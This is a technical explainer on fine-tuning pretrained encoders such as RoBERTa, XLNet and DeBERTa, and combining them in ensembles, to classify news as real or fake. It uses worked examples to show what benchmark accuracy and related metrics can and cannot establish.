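# Fake news detection with fine-tuned language models and ensembles: what benchmark accuracy can and cannot show

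## What does a fake news classifier do, and what does its accuracy count?

A fake news classifier is a computer model that takes the text of a news item and labels it "real" or "fake", usually with a probability. Most recent classifiers start from a pretrained language model, a neural network already trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. Researchers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled news items. Some researchers combine several fine-tuned models into an ensemble that gives a single answer. Papers on these systems often report accuracy above 95%, and on some datasets above 99%.

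Interest in detecting fake news grew after the 2016 US presidential election. *A Survey of Fake News* (Zhou and Zafarani, 2018) cites a count from the critical months of the campaign in which the twenty most-discussed fake election stories drew about 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments on Facebook, compared with about 7.4 million for the twenty most-discussed stories from 19 major news websites. Human fact-checkers work through claims one at a time, so a program that can sort thousands of articles in minutes is appealing.

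### What the label can mean

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of fake news. Zhou and Zafarani give a broad definition and a narrow one. The broad definition is false news, where "news" includes articles, speeches, claims and social media posts. The narrow definition is "intentionally false news published by a news outlet". Zhou and Zafarani note that the broad definition fits most existing datasets better, because those usually record whether a statement is true but seldom what its author intended.

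*The science of fake news*, an essay led by David Lazer and first published in *Science* in 2018 (Baum, Menczer and colleagues, 2023), instead defines fake news by its publisher. Fake news is "fabricated information that mimics the output of the news media in form", from outlets that lack a news organisation's editorial process and intent. The essay recommends measuring it publisher by publisher, which also means researchers don't have to judge every story.

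In official usage, "misinformation" and "disinformation" differ by motive. The European Commission defines disinformation as false or misleading content spread to deceive or for economic or political gain, and misinformation as such content shared without harmful intent. Academics define misinformation less consistently. Of the 150 experts who answered *A survey of expert views on misinformation* in the winter of 2022–23, 43% defined it as "false and misleading information" with no mention of motive, and 30% added that the spreading must be unintentional. Baum and colleagues use the wider sense, which applies regardless of motive, and treat fake news as one kind of misinformation. The wider sense is also more practical for work on classifiers, since motive is rarely on record.

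In a dataset, "fake" can mean a false claim, an intent to deceive, an unreliable publisher or satire, and an article can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. A reporter who copies the wrong unemployment figure publishes a falsehood without meaning to deceive. Cherry-picked facts can mislead even though each is true. A site known for hoaxes may publish correct football scores. A satirical piece can be entirely false, yet every reader may recognize it as a joke, and 77% of the surveyed experts disagreed that satirical news is misinformation.

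Dataset builders tend to use coarse labels because finer ones cost more. *Yesterday's News* (2024), a study of how misinformation detectors perform on unfamiliar data, distinguishes labels on single claims, whole articles and publishers. Checking each claim gives high-quality labels but can be prohibitively expensive, so articles are often labelled by their publisher's record, even though a publisher's articles may not all deserve the same label. Labels on whole articles are also coarse, because an article may contain one blatant lie among many accurate statements. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) assesses 36 datasets of claims and nine of longer passages, and warns of spurious correlations and of items too ambiguous for anyone to judge.

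### From text to label

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure*, writes the task as a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0, 1\}$, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of news texts, 1 means fake and 0 means real. The function's only input is the text. In practice the model computes a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold, normally 0.5, turns it into a label.

Seeing only an article's text severely limits a classifier, because deciding whether a claim is true generally takes evidence from outside the text. Suppose one article reports that a town council voted 7–2 on Tuesday to close the library, and another reports that it voted 7–2 to keep the library open. The articles have the same tone and nearly the same words, but at most one is true, and finding out which means checking the council's minutes. A pretrained model may have picked up some facts during pretraining, but the classifier does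 not look anything up, and it cannot have learned of a vote that took place last week.

The text does carry style. Zhou and Zafarani connect the hope of detecting falsehood by style to forensic psychology, particularly the Undeutsch hypothesis, which holds that an account of a real experience differs in style and quality from an invented one. They caution that psychologists developed such theories for deceptive statements and testimony, and that researchers still had to test them on news. Their survey cites a mean accuracy of 54% for people detecting deception across more than 100 experiments, only slightly better than chance. By comparison, a classifier with 98% accuracy is surprising. Verma argues that either the problem is easier than it looks or the score measures something other than the ability to assess truth.

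### Training, validation and test sets

A large model can memorise the articles it trains on, so a high score on those articles is weak evidence that it can classify others. Researchers therefore divide a dataset into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights, and the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose settings, such as when to stop training. They keep the test set aside until the end and normally publish the model's accuracy on it. If they used test scores to pick the best version, the published accuracy would be unreliable, because that version might have scored highest by luck on those particular articles.

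The usual division is a random split, which assigns each article to a part at random. Verma's reference split puts 70% of the articles into training, 10% into validation and 20% into testing, and keeps the share of fake articles the same in each part.

A random split makes the training and test sets resemble each other. If a single website supplied 3,000 of the fake articles, about 2,100 would go into the training set and about 600 into the test set, all with that site's usual layout and phrasing. The test set therefore contains new articles, but almost no new publishers, topics or months.

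### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 real and 1,000 fake articles, and a classifier wrongly flags 10 of the real ones and misses 30 of the fake ones.

| | Labelled fake | Labelled real | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as fake | 970 | 10 | 980 |
| Passed as real | 30 | 990 | 1,020 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Statisticians call the four inner cells a confusion matrix. Each of the common measures condenses this matrix into one number. Opitz (2024) points out in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that any such number loses information.

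| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all articles that get the right label | (970 + 990) / 2,000 = 98% |
| Precision | share of flagged articles that are labelled fake | 970 / 980 = 99.0% |
| Recall | share of articles labelled fake that the model flags | 970 / 1,000 = 97% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.990 × 0.970 / (0.990 + 0.970) = 98.0% |

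F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier that flags the most blatant tenth of the fakes and no real articles has a precision of 100%, a recall of 10%, and an F1 of 18%.

Precision, recall and F1 in the table are for the "fake" class. For the "real" class, precision is 990 / 1,020, or 97.1%, and recall is 99%. Averaging each measure over the two classes gives macro precision, macro recall and macro F1. Macro recall in the example is the mean of 97% and 99%, which is 98%, the same as the accuracy. The two are always equal when the classes are the same size. When one class is larger they can differ, because accuracy depends on the class shares in the dataset, while macro recall weights the classes equally. Opitz shows that a model that guesses between two classes has an expected macro recall of 0.5 whatever those shares are. Precision,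 like accuracy, changes with the share of fakes.

All of these figures describe the classifier at one threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would usually catch more fakes and flag more real articles. ROC-AUC and average precision summarise all thresholds, so they measure how well the scores rank the articles. ROC-AUC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of real articles that the model flags. It equals the probability that a random fake article scores higher than a random real one, as *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves.

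If a classifier scores two fake articles 0.9 and 0.6 and two real ones 0.7 and 0.2, the fake article scores higher in three of the four possible fake-real pairs, so ROC-AUC is 0.75. Average precision is the mean of the precision measured at each fake article's score. At 0.9 the model has flagged one article, which is fake, so precision is 1. At 0.6 it has flagged three, two of them fake, so precision is 2/3. The mean is 0.83.

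*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) relates ROC-AUC and average precision through a threshold set at the score of a randomly chosen fake article. ROC-AUC is one minus the expected false positive rate at that threshold, and average precision corresponds to the expected precision there. A random ordering gets a ROC-AUC of 0.5 on any dataset, but its average precision is about equal to the share of fake articles, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains. An average precision of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance on a balanced test set, but far better than chance where one article in a hundred is fake.

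### A model with only one answer

Accuracy can mislead even on a classifier's own test set, with no change of publishers or topics. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, trained several models on LIAR, a collection of 12,836 short statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated for truthfulness. One of them, the widely used pretrained language model RoBERTa, had a test-set accuracy of 0.67, a precision of 0.34, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.40. The last three figures suggest that the model had no skill at the task, even though it classified about two-thirds of the statements correctly.

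RoBERTa's accuracy and its macro recall, precision and F1 match those of a model that gives every statement the same label, on a test set where 67% of the statements carry that label. Such a model has an accuracy of 0.67. Its recall is 1 for the larger class and 0 for the smaller, so its macro recall is 0.50. Its precision is 0.67 for the larger class and, by the usual convention, 0 for the class it never predicts, which averages to 0.335. Its F1 scores are 0.80 and 0, which average to 0.40.

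The margins of error also fit a model that assigns every item to the larger class. Yuan and Zobel drew 100 new samples from the test results, with replacement, to see how far the scores depended on the choice of test items. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.017, as expected, because such a model's accuracy equals the larger class's share of the sample, which varies. Recall stayed at 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.000, which would be very unlikely if the model gave both answers. This explanation is still inferred from the arithmetic, since Yuan and Zobel do not state that their figures are macro averages, or how they reduced LIAR's six grades of truthfulness to two classes.

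The seven models in this comparison had accuracies between 0.63 and 0.68, and RoBERTa only matched logistic regression, a simple statistical method. A ranking by accuracy would have placed last the random forest, which combines many decision trees, even though it had the highest F1, at 0.49.

The example is better evidence about accuracy as a measure than about RoBERTa. Yuan and Zobel repeated the training with 100 different random seeds, which set chance elements such as the order of the training examples. RoBERTa's mean accuracy was 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.018, so the earlier 0.67 is about eight standard deviations higher. The repeated runs may have used a test set with classes of equal size, which would also explain why their accuracy and recall are the same. If so, 0.52 is barely better than random guessing.

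### What a test score estimates

Even with sound figures for both classes, a score comes from one particular set of articles. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of what benchmark scores can support, distinguishes the error measured on a test set from the expected error, which is the average over endless new items from the same distribution. The first is a fair estimate of the second if the test items are independent of the model, are drawn independently from a single distribution, and are numerous enough. The 2,000 articles in the worked example are enough, since an accuracy of 98% then has a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. If the other two conditions hold, the classifier should correctly label about 98 in 100 further articles collected and labeled in the same way.

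Drawing a conclusion that goes beyond the measured score requires further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as $M(F) \wedge A \to I$, where $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models, $A$ is the added assumptions and $I$ is the inference. To infer that a classifier detects fake news, one must assume, among other things, that the dataset's labels capture what fake news is (content validity) and that the score would hold under relevant changes to the test (external validity).

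Verma states the difficulty in terms of two error rates. The expected error in use is

$$R_{\text{dep}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(d,y) \sim \mathcal{P}_{\text{dep}}}\big[\mathbb{I}[f(d) \neq y]\big],$$

which is the probability that the classifier gives the wrong label to a document $d$ with true label $y$, drawn from the stream of news where someone will use it. A test set estimates the same quantity for documents drawn from the dataset, and the two agree in general only if the dataset and the stream are alike.

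Verma divides a document into the content that bears on its truth and a "provenance signature", the style and formatting habits of its publisher. Training doesn't guarantee that a classifier uses the content. It only reduces the model's errors on the dataset, and the signature may serve that purpose just as well. A larger model or more data of the same kind doesn't change this. An accuracy of 98% therefore estimates performance on more data drawn the same way. Any broader claim needs an argument that the world resembles the dataset in its publishers, topics, share of fakes and definition of "fake".

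## How are RoBERTa, XLNet and DeBERTa trained to label news?

RoBERTa, XLNet and DeBERTa are pretrained language models from 2019 and 2020. RoBERTa came from Facebook and the University of Washington, XLNet from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, and DeBERTa from Microsoft. All three build on BERT, a 2018 Google model, and are transformers, neural networks that process the words of a text in parallel. Such models, called encoders, turn text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that a classifier can use.

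Pretraining, in which these models learn to predict words, takes far more computation than fine-tuning. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that pretraining its large model took about 20 days on 96 graphics processors. Fine-tuning a classifier usually takes an hour or two on one processor, according to *COVID-Twitter-BERT* (Müller, Salathé and Kummervold, 2020).

### From a headline to a probability

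Suppose the training set contains the headline "Miracle tea cures diabetes", labelled fake. The headline and all the numbers in this example are invented.

The software first splits the headline into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 in RoBERTa's case. Common words usually get their own token and rarer ones are split into pieces, so the headline might become "Mir", "acle", "tea", "cures" and "diabetes". The software also adds a special marker at the start.

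The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector learned in pretraining. The vector has 768 numbers in the "base" versions of these models and 1,024 in the "large" ones. RoBERTa adds a second vector for the token's position. Without this second vector, the network could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

Next, self-attention mixes information between tokens. The model multiplies the matrix of token vectors by three learned matrices to get queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, and computes

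$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query vector. Each pair of tokens gets a score, softmax turns a token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the token's new vector is the weighted average of all the values. Say "cures" scores 2 with "diabetes", 1 with "tea" and with "acle", and 0 with itself and the other two tokens. The weights are then 0.47 for "diabetes", 0.17 each for "tea" and "acle", and 0.06 for each of the rest, so nearly half of the new vector for "cures" comes from "diabetes". A small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. The base models repeat these steps in 12 layers, each with 12 sets of attention weights side by side. The large models have 24 layers with 16 sets each.

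After the last layer, the vector at the marker, $h$, summarises the whole headline. Fine-tuning adds a classification layer, $z = Wh + b$, which produces one score for "real" and one for "fake". Its weights start random because pretraining doesn't include this layer. Some researchers add a slightly larger classifier. In *Misinformation Detection using Large Language Models with Explainability*, Patel, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) use two weight matrices with dropout between them. Dropout sets some of the numbers to zero at random during training to discourage memorisation.

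Softmax turns the two scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If the scores are 1.2 for "fake" and −0.4 for "real", their exponentials are 3.32 and 0.67, and the probability of "fake" is 3.32 / (3.32 + 0.67) = 0.83. That is above 0.5, so the classifier outputs "fake".

During training, the software compares this probability with the label by computing the cross-entropy loss,

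$$L = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the other. The loss is therefore minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class, here −log 0.83 = 0.18. Had the label been "real", the loss would have been −log 0.17 = 1.78. Confident mistakes cost the most: a probability of 0.01 for the labelled class gives a loss of 4.6.

The derivative of the loss with respect to each score is $p_k - y_k$, or −0.17 for "fake" and +0.17 for "real". An update therefore raises the "fake" score and lowers the "real" one. The chain rule carries the correction back through every layer to the embeddings, and each weight $\theta$ changes by the rule

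$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In practice the software averages the loss over a batch of articles and uses a method such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. If repeated updates move the scores to 1.6 and −0.7, the probability of "fake" rises to 0.91 and the loss falls to 0.10.

The label is the only information about truth in this calculation. If a dataset builder had mistakenly labelled the headline "real", the same procedure would have raised the "real" score. The loss is the same whether the classifier relies on the medical claim, the word "miracle" or the missing full stops typical of the website.

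### RoBERTa: the same task with more training

BERT's main pretraining task is masked language modelling. The software picks 15% of the tokens at random and replaces most of them with a mask symbol, and the model predicts the originals from the words on both sides. It maximises

$$\sum_{i \in C} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde{x}),$$

where $C$ is the set of chosen positions, $x_i$ is the original token and $\tilde{x}$ is the altered text. BERT also learned next-sentence prediction, which means deciding whether two passages stood next to each other in a document.

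Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's architecture but changed how they trained it. They dropped next-sentence prediction, chose new words to mask each time they reused a text, used larger batches, trained for longer and increased the training text from 16 to 160 gigabytes. They added some of these changes one at a time and measured the effect on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT's large version scored 86.6%, and the new procedure scored 89.0% on about the same text. Using ten times as much text brought the smallest gain, to 89.3%, and training for five times as many steps raised the score to 90.2%.

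Almost half of RoBERTa's pretraining text, 76 gigabytes, consists of 63 million English news articles that a web crawler collected between September 2016 and February 2019. A classifier can benefit from this exposure to journalistic style, names and often-repeated facts. But pretraining rewards the model for predicting the word that the writer used, whether or not the sentence is true. The model learns to complete "Canberra is the capital of" with "Australia" because many texts do, and it learns an often-repeated rumour in the same way. Fake news datasets from the same years may also overlap with the crawl, in which case RoBERTa's pretraining included some of the test articles, though not their labels.

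Liu and colleagues found that leaving out next-sentence prediction made no difference or helped slightly on the general language tests they ran, although it might seem useful for spotting a headline that doesn't fit its article.

### XLNet: predicting words in many orders

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, point out two weaknesses of masked language modelling. The mask symbol never occurs in real text, and BERT predicts each hidden word without regard to the other hidden words. They illustrate the second weakness with "New York is a city". If "New" and "York" are the words to predict and $c$ stands for the other three words, BERT maximises

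$$\log p(\text{New} \mid c) + \log p(\text{York} \mid c),$$

while XLNet may maximise

$$\log p(\text{New} \mid c) + \log p(\text{York} \mid \text{New}, c).$$

XLNet can therefore learn that "York" often follows "New". In general, it draws a random order $\mathbf{z}$ of the positions in a text and predicts tokens in that order, each from the ones before it:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z}} \left[ \sum_t \log p_\theta(x_{z_t} \mid \mathbf{x}_{\mathbf{z}_{<t}}) \right].$$

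During pretraining, XLNet predicts words in many different orders, while the words keep their places in the sentence. It thus learns to use words on both sides of the one it predicts. Predicting every token this way made training slow, so the large model predicts only about the last sixth of each order. Fine-tuning involves no reordering, and the network then works like an ordinary transformer with a classification layer on top.

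Yang and colleagues trained XLNet on the same text as BERT, with nearly the same settings. It scored 88.4% on MNLI, compared with 87.3% for the best of three BERT variants. Liu and colleagues then beat the published XLNet scores with RoBERTa, which still learned by predicting masked words. They questioned how much the training task matters compared with the amount of data and training. In a later version of their paper, Yang and colleagues trained XLNet with RoBERTa's settings, and it scored 90.8% on MNLI to RoBERTa's 90.2%. The gains were larger on tests with longer passages, which they suggest is because XLNet stores vectors from one segment of a text and reuses them in the next.

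That ability could help with a long article whose later paragraphs qualify the earlier ones, but it doesn't make the predictions more truthful. The two opposite reports of the council's library vote are both ordinary English, and training on word prediction does little to make a model assign the accurate one a higher probability.

### DeBERTa: separate vectors for content and position

RoBERTa adds a token's position vector to its content vector before the first layer, so everything afterwards works on the sum. He and colleagues keep the two apart in DeBERTa. They write the attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$ as

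$$A_{i,j} = H_i H_j^\top + H_i P_{j|i}^\top + P_{i|j} H_j^\top + P_{i|j} P_{j|i}^\top,$$

where $H_i$ is the content of token $i$ and $P_{i|j}$ is its position relative to token $j$. The four terms compare content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. DeBERTa leaves out the last term because it adds little when positions are relative. The model can thus learn that "not" matters a great deal to "guilty" when it comes right before it, and much less when it is ten words away.

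Relative positions are sometimes not enough. In "a new store opened beside the new mall", both "store" and "mall" follow "new", but only "store" is the subject. DeBERTa therefore also uses each word's absolute position in the sentence, but only in the last step of predicting a masked word.

Pengcheng He and colleagues trained base versions of DeBERTa and RoBERTa on the same text and fine-tuned each five times. DeBERTa's MNLI scores ranged from 86.1% to 86.5% and RoBERTa's from 84.7% to 85.0%, so the gap between the models was larger than the variation between runs. Removing any one of DeBERTa's new parts lowered its MNLI score by less than half a point, but lowered its score on RACE, a set of school reading-comprehension questions, by 1.4 to 2.4 points.

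Better handling of word position can help a classifier represent who did what to whom. For example, "The bank sued the senator" and "The senator sued the bank" use the same words but make different claims. Identifying a headline's claim is only the first step in checking whether it is true.

| Large version | RoBERTa | XLNet | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining task | predict masked words | predict words in random orders | predict masked words |
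| Position | added to content | relative | separate vector, relative |
| Pretraining text | 160 GB | about 158 GB | 78 GB |
| Dedicated news collection | 76 GB of web news | 16 GB of newswire | none |
| MNLI accuracy | 90.2% | 90.8% | 91.1% |

MNLI gives the model both sentences it has to compare, and RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer. A fake news classifier gets the article but no evidence to check it against, so a model that scores higher on these tests may not be better at detecting fake news. The differences on fake news look small. *A Hybrid Attention Framework for Fake News Detection with Large Language Models* (2025) reports F1 scores of 0.922 for BERT, 0.927 for XLNet and 0.930 for RoBERTa. A random forest trained on word counts, a much older method, scored 0.891.

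### Typical settings, and what truncation discards

Fine-tuning uses a low learning rate because large steps could quickly destroy what the model learned in pretraining. The original papers searched the following ranges, and those for BERT come from *BERT* (2018). In one pass, the model trains on every article once.

| Model | Learning rate | Batch size | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2e-5 to 5e-5 | 16 or 32 | 2 to 4 |
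| RoBERTa | 1e-5 to 3e-5 | 16 or 32 | up to 10 |
| DeBERTa, base | 1.5e-5 to 4e-5 | 16 to 64 | up to 10 |
| DeBERTa, large | 5e-6 to 1e-5 | 16 to 64 | up to 10 |

The notation 2e-5 means 0.00002. With 14,000 training articles, a batch size of 16 and three passes, the model's weights change 2,625 times.

More passes can make a classifier overconfident. Raza, Abdulkadir and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing fake news detection with transformer-based deep learning*, trained BERT for 25 passes on a collection of about 72,000 articles. The loss fell to 0.001 on the training articles but was 0.539 on the validation articles, even though the model classified 96% of those correctly. Such a high loss with so few errors suggests that the model was extremely confident in many of its wrong answers, which accuracy doesn't measure.

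Researchers also set a maximum length and cut off any text beyond it. Common limits range from 128 tokens, as in *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), to 512, the longest input in RoBERTa's pretraining. At an average of about four tokens for every three English words, these limits are roughly 95 and 380 words. Shorter inputs take much less computation because self-attention compares every token with every other, and a 512-token text has 16 times as many pairs as a 128-token one.

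A tweet fits into 128 tokens, but an 800-word article loses more than half its text even when the limit is 512. The classifier receives the headline and the opening, which often include a place name or a news agency's name, but not later material such as quotations, the other side's reply or a note that the story is satire. An article with an accurate opening and a fabricated ending may therefore look sound. Longer inputs can help on other tasks. He and colleagues raised DeBERTa's accuracy on RACE from 86.3% to 86.8% by increasing the input length from 512 to 768 tokens.

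Cleaning the text can discard information too. In *Transformer-based Language Model Fine-tuning Methods for COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed links, symbols and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). Many standard lists of stop words include "not", so using one would make "masks do not cause illness" and "masks cause illness" the same input.

### Training all the weights or only the last layer

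The procedure above is full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight in the model. Another method needs less computation. It freezes the encoder, computes each article's vector once, and trains only a small classifier on those vectors. For a base model, a linear classifier has 1,538 parameters (768 × 2 weights plus two constants), while full fine-tuning of RoBERTa's base version adjusts about 125 million.

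A frozen encoder needs less memory and is less likely to memorise a small dataset, but the classifier can only use distinctions already present in the encoder's vectors. RoBERTa's pretraining has no task specific to the marker at the start of the text, so before fine-tuning the marker's vector may summarise an article poorly, and people often average the vectors of all the tokens instead. Full fine-tuning can reshape the vectors around the labels, but it also gives the model more ways to fit the habits of particular publishers.

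Patel and colleagues combined the two methods. They first trained only the classification layer, then gradually unfroze the encoder, with lower learning rates for the layers closest to the input. On a mix of COVID-19 posts and celebrity news, RoBERTa reached an F1 of 0.88. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with about half as many weights, matched that score and took 397 seconds per pass, compared with 880 for RoBERTa. Patel and colleagues give no separate score for the frozen stage, so we can't tell how much the unfreezing added.

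Some methods also adjust only a small share of the encoder's weights, or a small set of added ones. *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection* (2026) used one to train RoBERTa to recognise biased sentences in news, and reached a macro F1 of 0.85. Another team had reported 0.93 on the same dataset after updating all the weights, but it also tuned its settings and divided the data differently, so the gap can't be attributed to full fine-tuning alone. Changing only the evaluation procedure moved another model's score from 0.814 to 0.836.

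### Further pretraining on COVID-19 tweets

A general model may have seen little text on a new subject, so researchers can continue its pretraining on unlabelled text about that subject before they fine-tune it. Müller and colleagues made COVID-Twitter-BERT (CT-BERT) this way. They collected 160 million English tweets about the coronavirus between 12 January and 16 April 2020, removed retweets and near-duplicates, and continued training the large version of BERT on the remaining 22.5 million.

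CT-BERT had a mean F1 of 0.833 across five classification tasks, compared with 0.802 for the original model. The gains were largest on health topics. F1 for distinguishing personal stories from news in COVID-19 tweets rose from 0.931 to 0.949, which closed 26% of the gap to a perfect score. On film reviews, it rose from 0.937 to 0.944.

The COVID-19 result may somewhat overstate the benefit of further pretraining, because the test tweets came from the collection Müller and colleagues used for that pretraining. But this overlap can't explain the whole gain, since scores rose almost as much, relative to the room for improvement, on vaccine tweets from 2011 to 2016.

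None of the five tasks involved deciding whether a tweet was true. Further pretraining can teach a model what "lockdown" means in 2020 and how people on Twitter write about it. But the tweets have no labels, so the model is trained to predict the text of rumours and corrections in the same way.

Chen and colleagues tested CT-BERT on fake news in January 2021. They fine-tuned several models on 6,420 social media posts about COVID-19, with a learning rate of 2e-5, a batch size of 64 and a limit of 128 tokens. The test set had 2,140 posts, so one percentage point of accuracy corresponds to about 21 posts. ALBERT in the table is a variant of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer.

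| Model | Accuracy | Errors in 2,140 posts |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, extra large | 97.4% | 55 |
| BERT, base | 97.9% | 46 |
| BERT, large | 98.0% | 42 |
| RoBERTa, base | 98.4% | 35 |
| CT-BERT | 98.4% | 34 |
| RoBERTa, large | 98.6% | 30 |

CT-BERT made eight fewer errors than BERT-large, the model it is based on, but four more than RoBERTa-large, which had no special training on COVID-19. A different sample of posts could easily reverse differences this small, since the 95% margin of error on each accuracy is about half a percentage point, or 11 posts. Chen and colleagues also reported each model's best result rather than its average, which favours models whose results vary more from run to run.

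They then tried three changes to CT-BERT, which made 34 errors without them. Adding six terms such as "covid-19" and "lockdown" to its vocabulary, so that the tokenizer no longer split them into pieces, reduced the errors to 33. Adversarial training, which slightly shifts the embeddings in the direction that most increases the loss, reduced them to 29. Multiplying the scores before softmax by a factor that fell from 4 to 0.5 during training, so that the hardest posts dominated early on, reduced them to 28. All three changes together reduced them to 26, and combining the model with RoBERTa reduced them further.

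### Newer encoders in 2025 and 2026

Fake news studies still rely heavily on encoders from 2018 to 2020. *MANTIS* (2026), which tests detectors on rewritten news, uses BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa as its standard fine-tuned models. *A Large Language Model LLM Approach to COVID-19 Fake News Detection* (2026) fine-tunes BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT and a multilingual version of RoBERTa.

*DeBERTaV3* (He, Gao and Chen, 2021), which introduced the most direct successor to the three models, replaced masked-word prediction with replaced-token detection. A small generator model fills in masked words with plausible guesses, and the main model decides whether each token is original or a replacement. This change improved results on general tests, raising the base version's MNLI accuracy from 88.8% to 90.6%. It doesn't train the model to detect fake news, because every word the writer used counts as original,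 even in a lie.

There is much less evidence that DeBERTa improves results on news. Patel and colleagues list a small DeBERTaV3 among their candidate models but report results only for RoBERTa and DistilBERT. In the media bias study, a fine-tuned DeBERTa reached a macro F1 of 0.75, below BERT's 0.78 and RoBERTa's 0.85. A model that scores better on general language tests therefore won't necessarily classify news better, although results from one dataset and one training method aren't enough to rank the models.

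ModernBERT, an encoder from 2024, accepts up to 8,192 tokens (*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, 2025), enough for almost any news article without truncation. It outperformed RoBERTa and DeBERTa on most measures in *Mixture of Detectors* (2025), but the task was to distinguish human from machine writing. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) pretrained both models on the same French text and found that DeBERTaV3 did better overall on the benchmarks and learned more from the same amount of data, while ModernBERT was faster. Neither comparison measured performance on fake news. ModernBERT's most likely advantage there is its longer input, which would help only if an article's later paragraphs contain useful evidence that the opening lacks.

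## How much does combining several models raise the score?

On fake news benchmarks, an ensemble typically scores at most about one percentage point higher than its best member, and some ensembles score lower. Much of the detailed evidence comes from a winter 2020–21 contest on COVID-19 posts. Many teams entered combinations of BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and similar models, and their papers give enough figures to convert the scores into error counts.

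### Voting, weighting and stacking

Let $p_i(x)$ be the probability of "fake" that model $i$ gives to text $x$. Soft voting averages the probabilities of all $n$ models,

$$\bar{p}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(x),$$

and outputs "fake" if the average is above 0.5. Hard voting turns each probability into a label before it combines them. It counts the votes for "fake",

$$v(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}[p_i(x) > 0.5],$$

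and outputs "fake" if $v(x)$ is more than half of $n$. The two methods can disagree, as in this invented case:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft voting | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.45 | average 0.60, so "fake" |
| Hard voting | fake | real | real | two votes to one, so "real" |

Model A's prediction is nearly certain and the other two are close to undecided, but hard voting gives all three equal weight. Soft voting averages the models' predicted probabilities, so the more confident prediction has more influence. That helps if confident predictions are usually right and hurts if one of the models is overconfident.

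Gundapu and Mamidi (2021), in *Transformer based Automatic COVID-19 Fake News Detection System*, averaged the probabilities from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet. They give two examples of posts that the average labelled correctly but a majority vote would have got wrong. Only BERT correctly labelled a post about Bill Gates's shock at America's pandemic response as "real". Only XLNet gave the dataset's label, "fake", to a post that began "We will all come out stronger from this". Two selected examples don't show how often this happens. The second post also makes no claim that anyone could check, so a correct label there only means one that agrees with the dataset.

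Weighted voting replaces the plain average with $\sum_i w_i p_i(x)$, where the weights add up to 1. *Exploring Text-transformers in AAAI 2021 Shared Task* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2021) bases each model's weight on its F1 on validation data. These weights make little difference when the models are about equally good. F1 scores of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 give weights of 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330, and the average in the example above stays at 0.60.

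Stacking trains a further model to do the combining. With logistic regression as the combiner, the output is

$$\hat{p}(x) = \sigma\Big(a + \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\, p_i(x)\Big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where training sets $a$ and the $b_i$. The combiner can learn to rely on one model more than another, or to correct a model that says "fake" too readily. It should learn this from articles that the original models did not train on. On their own training articles nearly all of them are right and confident, so the combiner would learn to trust whichever model had memorised the most.

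### Why averaging helps, and where it stops

If someone fine-tuned the same model many times, with different random seeds or slightly different training articles, its score for a given article would vary. Suppose each of $n$ models has a score with variance $s^2$, and the scores of any two models have correlation $r$. The variance of the sum consists of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, so the average has variance

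$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[n s^2 + n(n-1)\, r s^2\Big] = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

The table shows how much of the original variance remains.

| Correlation $r$ | 1 model | 4 models | 16 models | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 63% | 53% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 85% | 81% | 80% |

If the models' scores are uncorrelated, every added model helps. At a correlation of 0.8, combining four models removes 15% of the variance, and adding twelve more removes only another 4%. Combining models that differ from each other therefore helps more than combining many similar ones.

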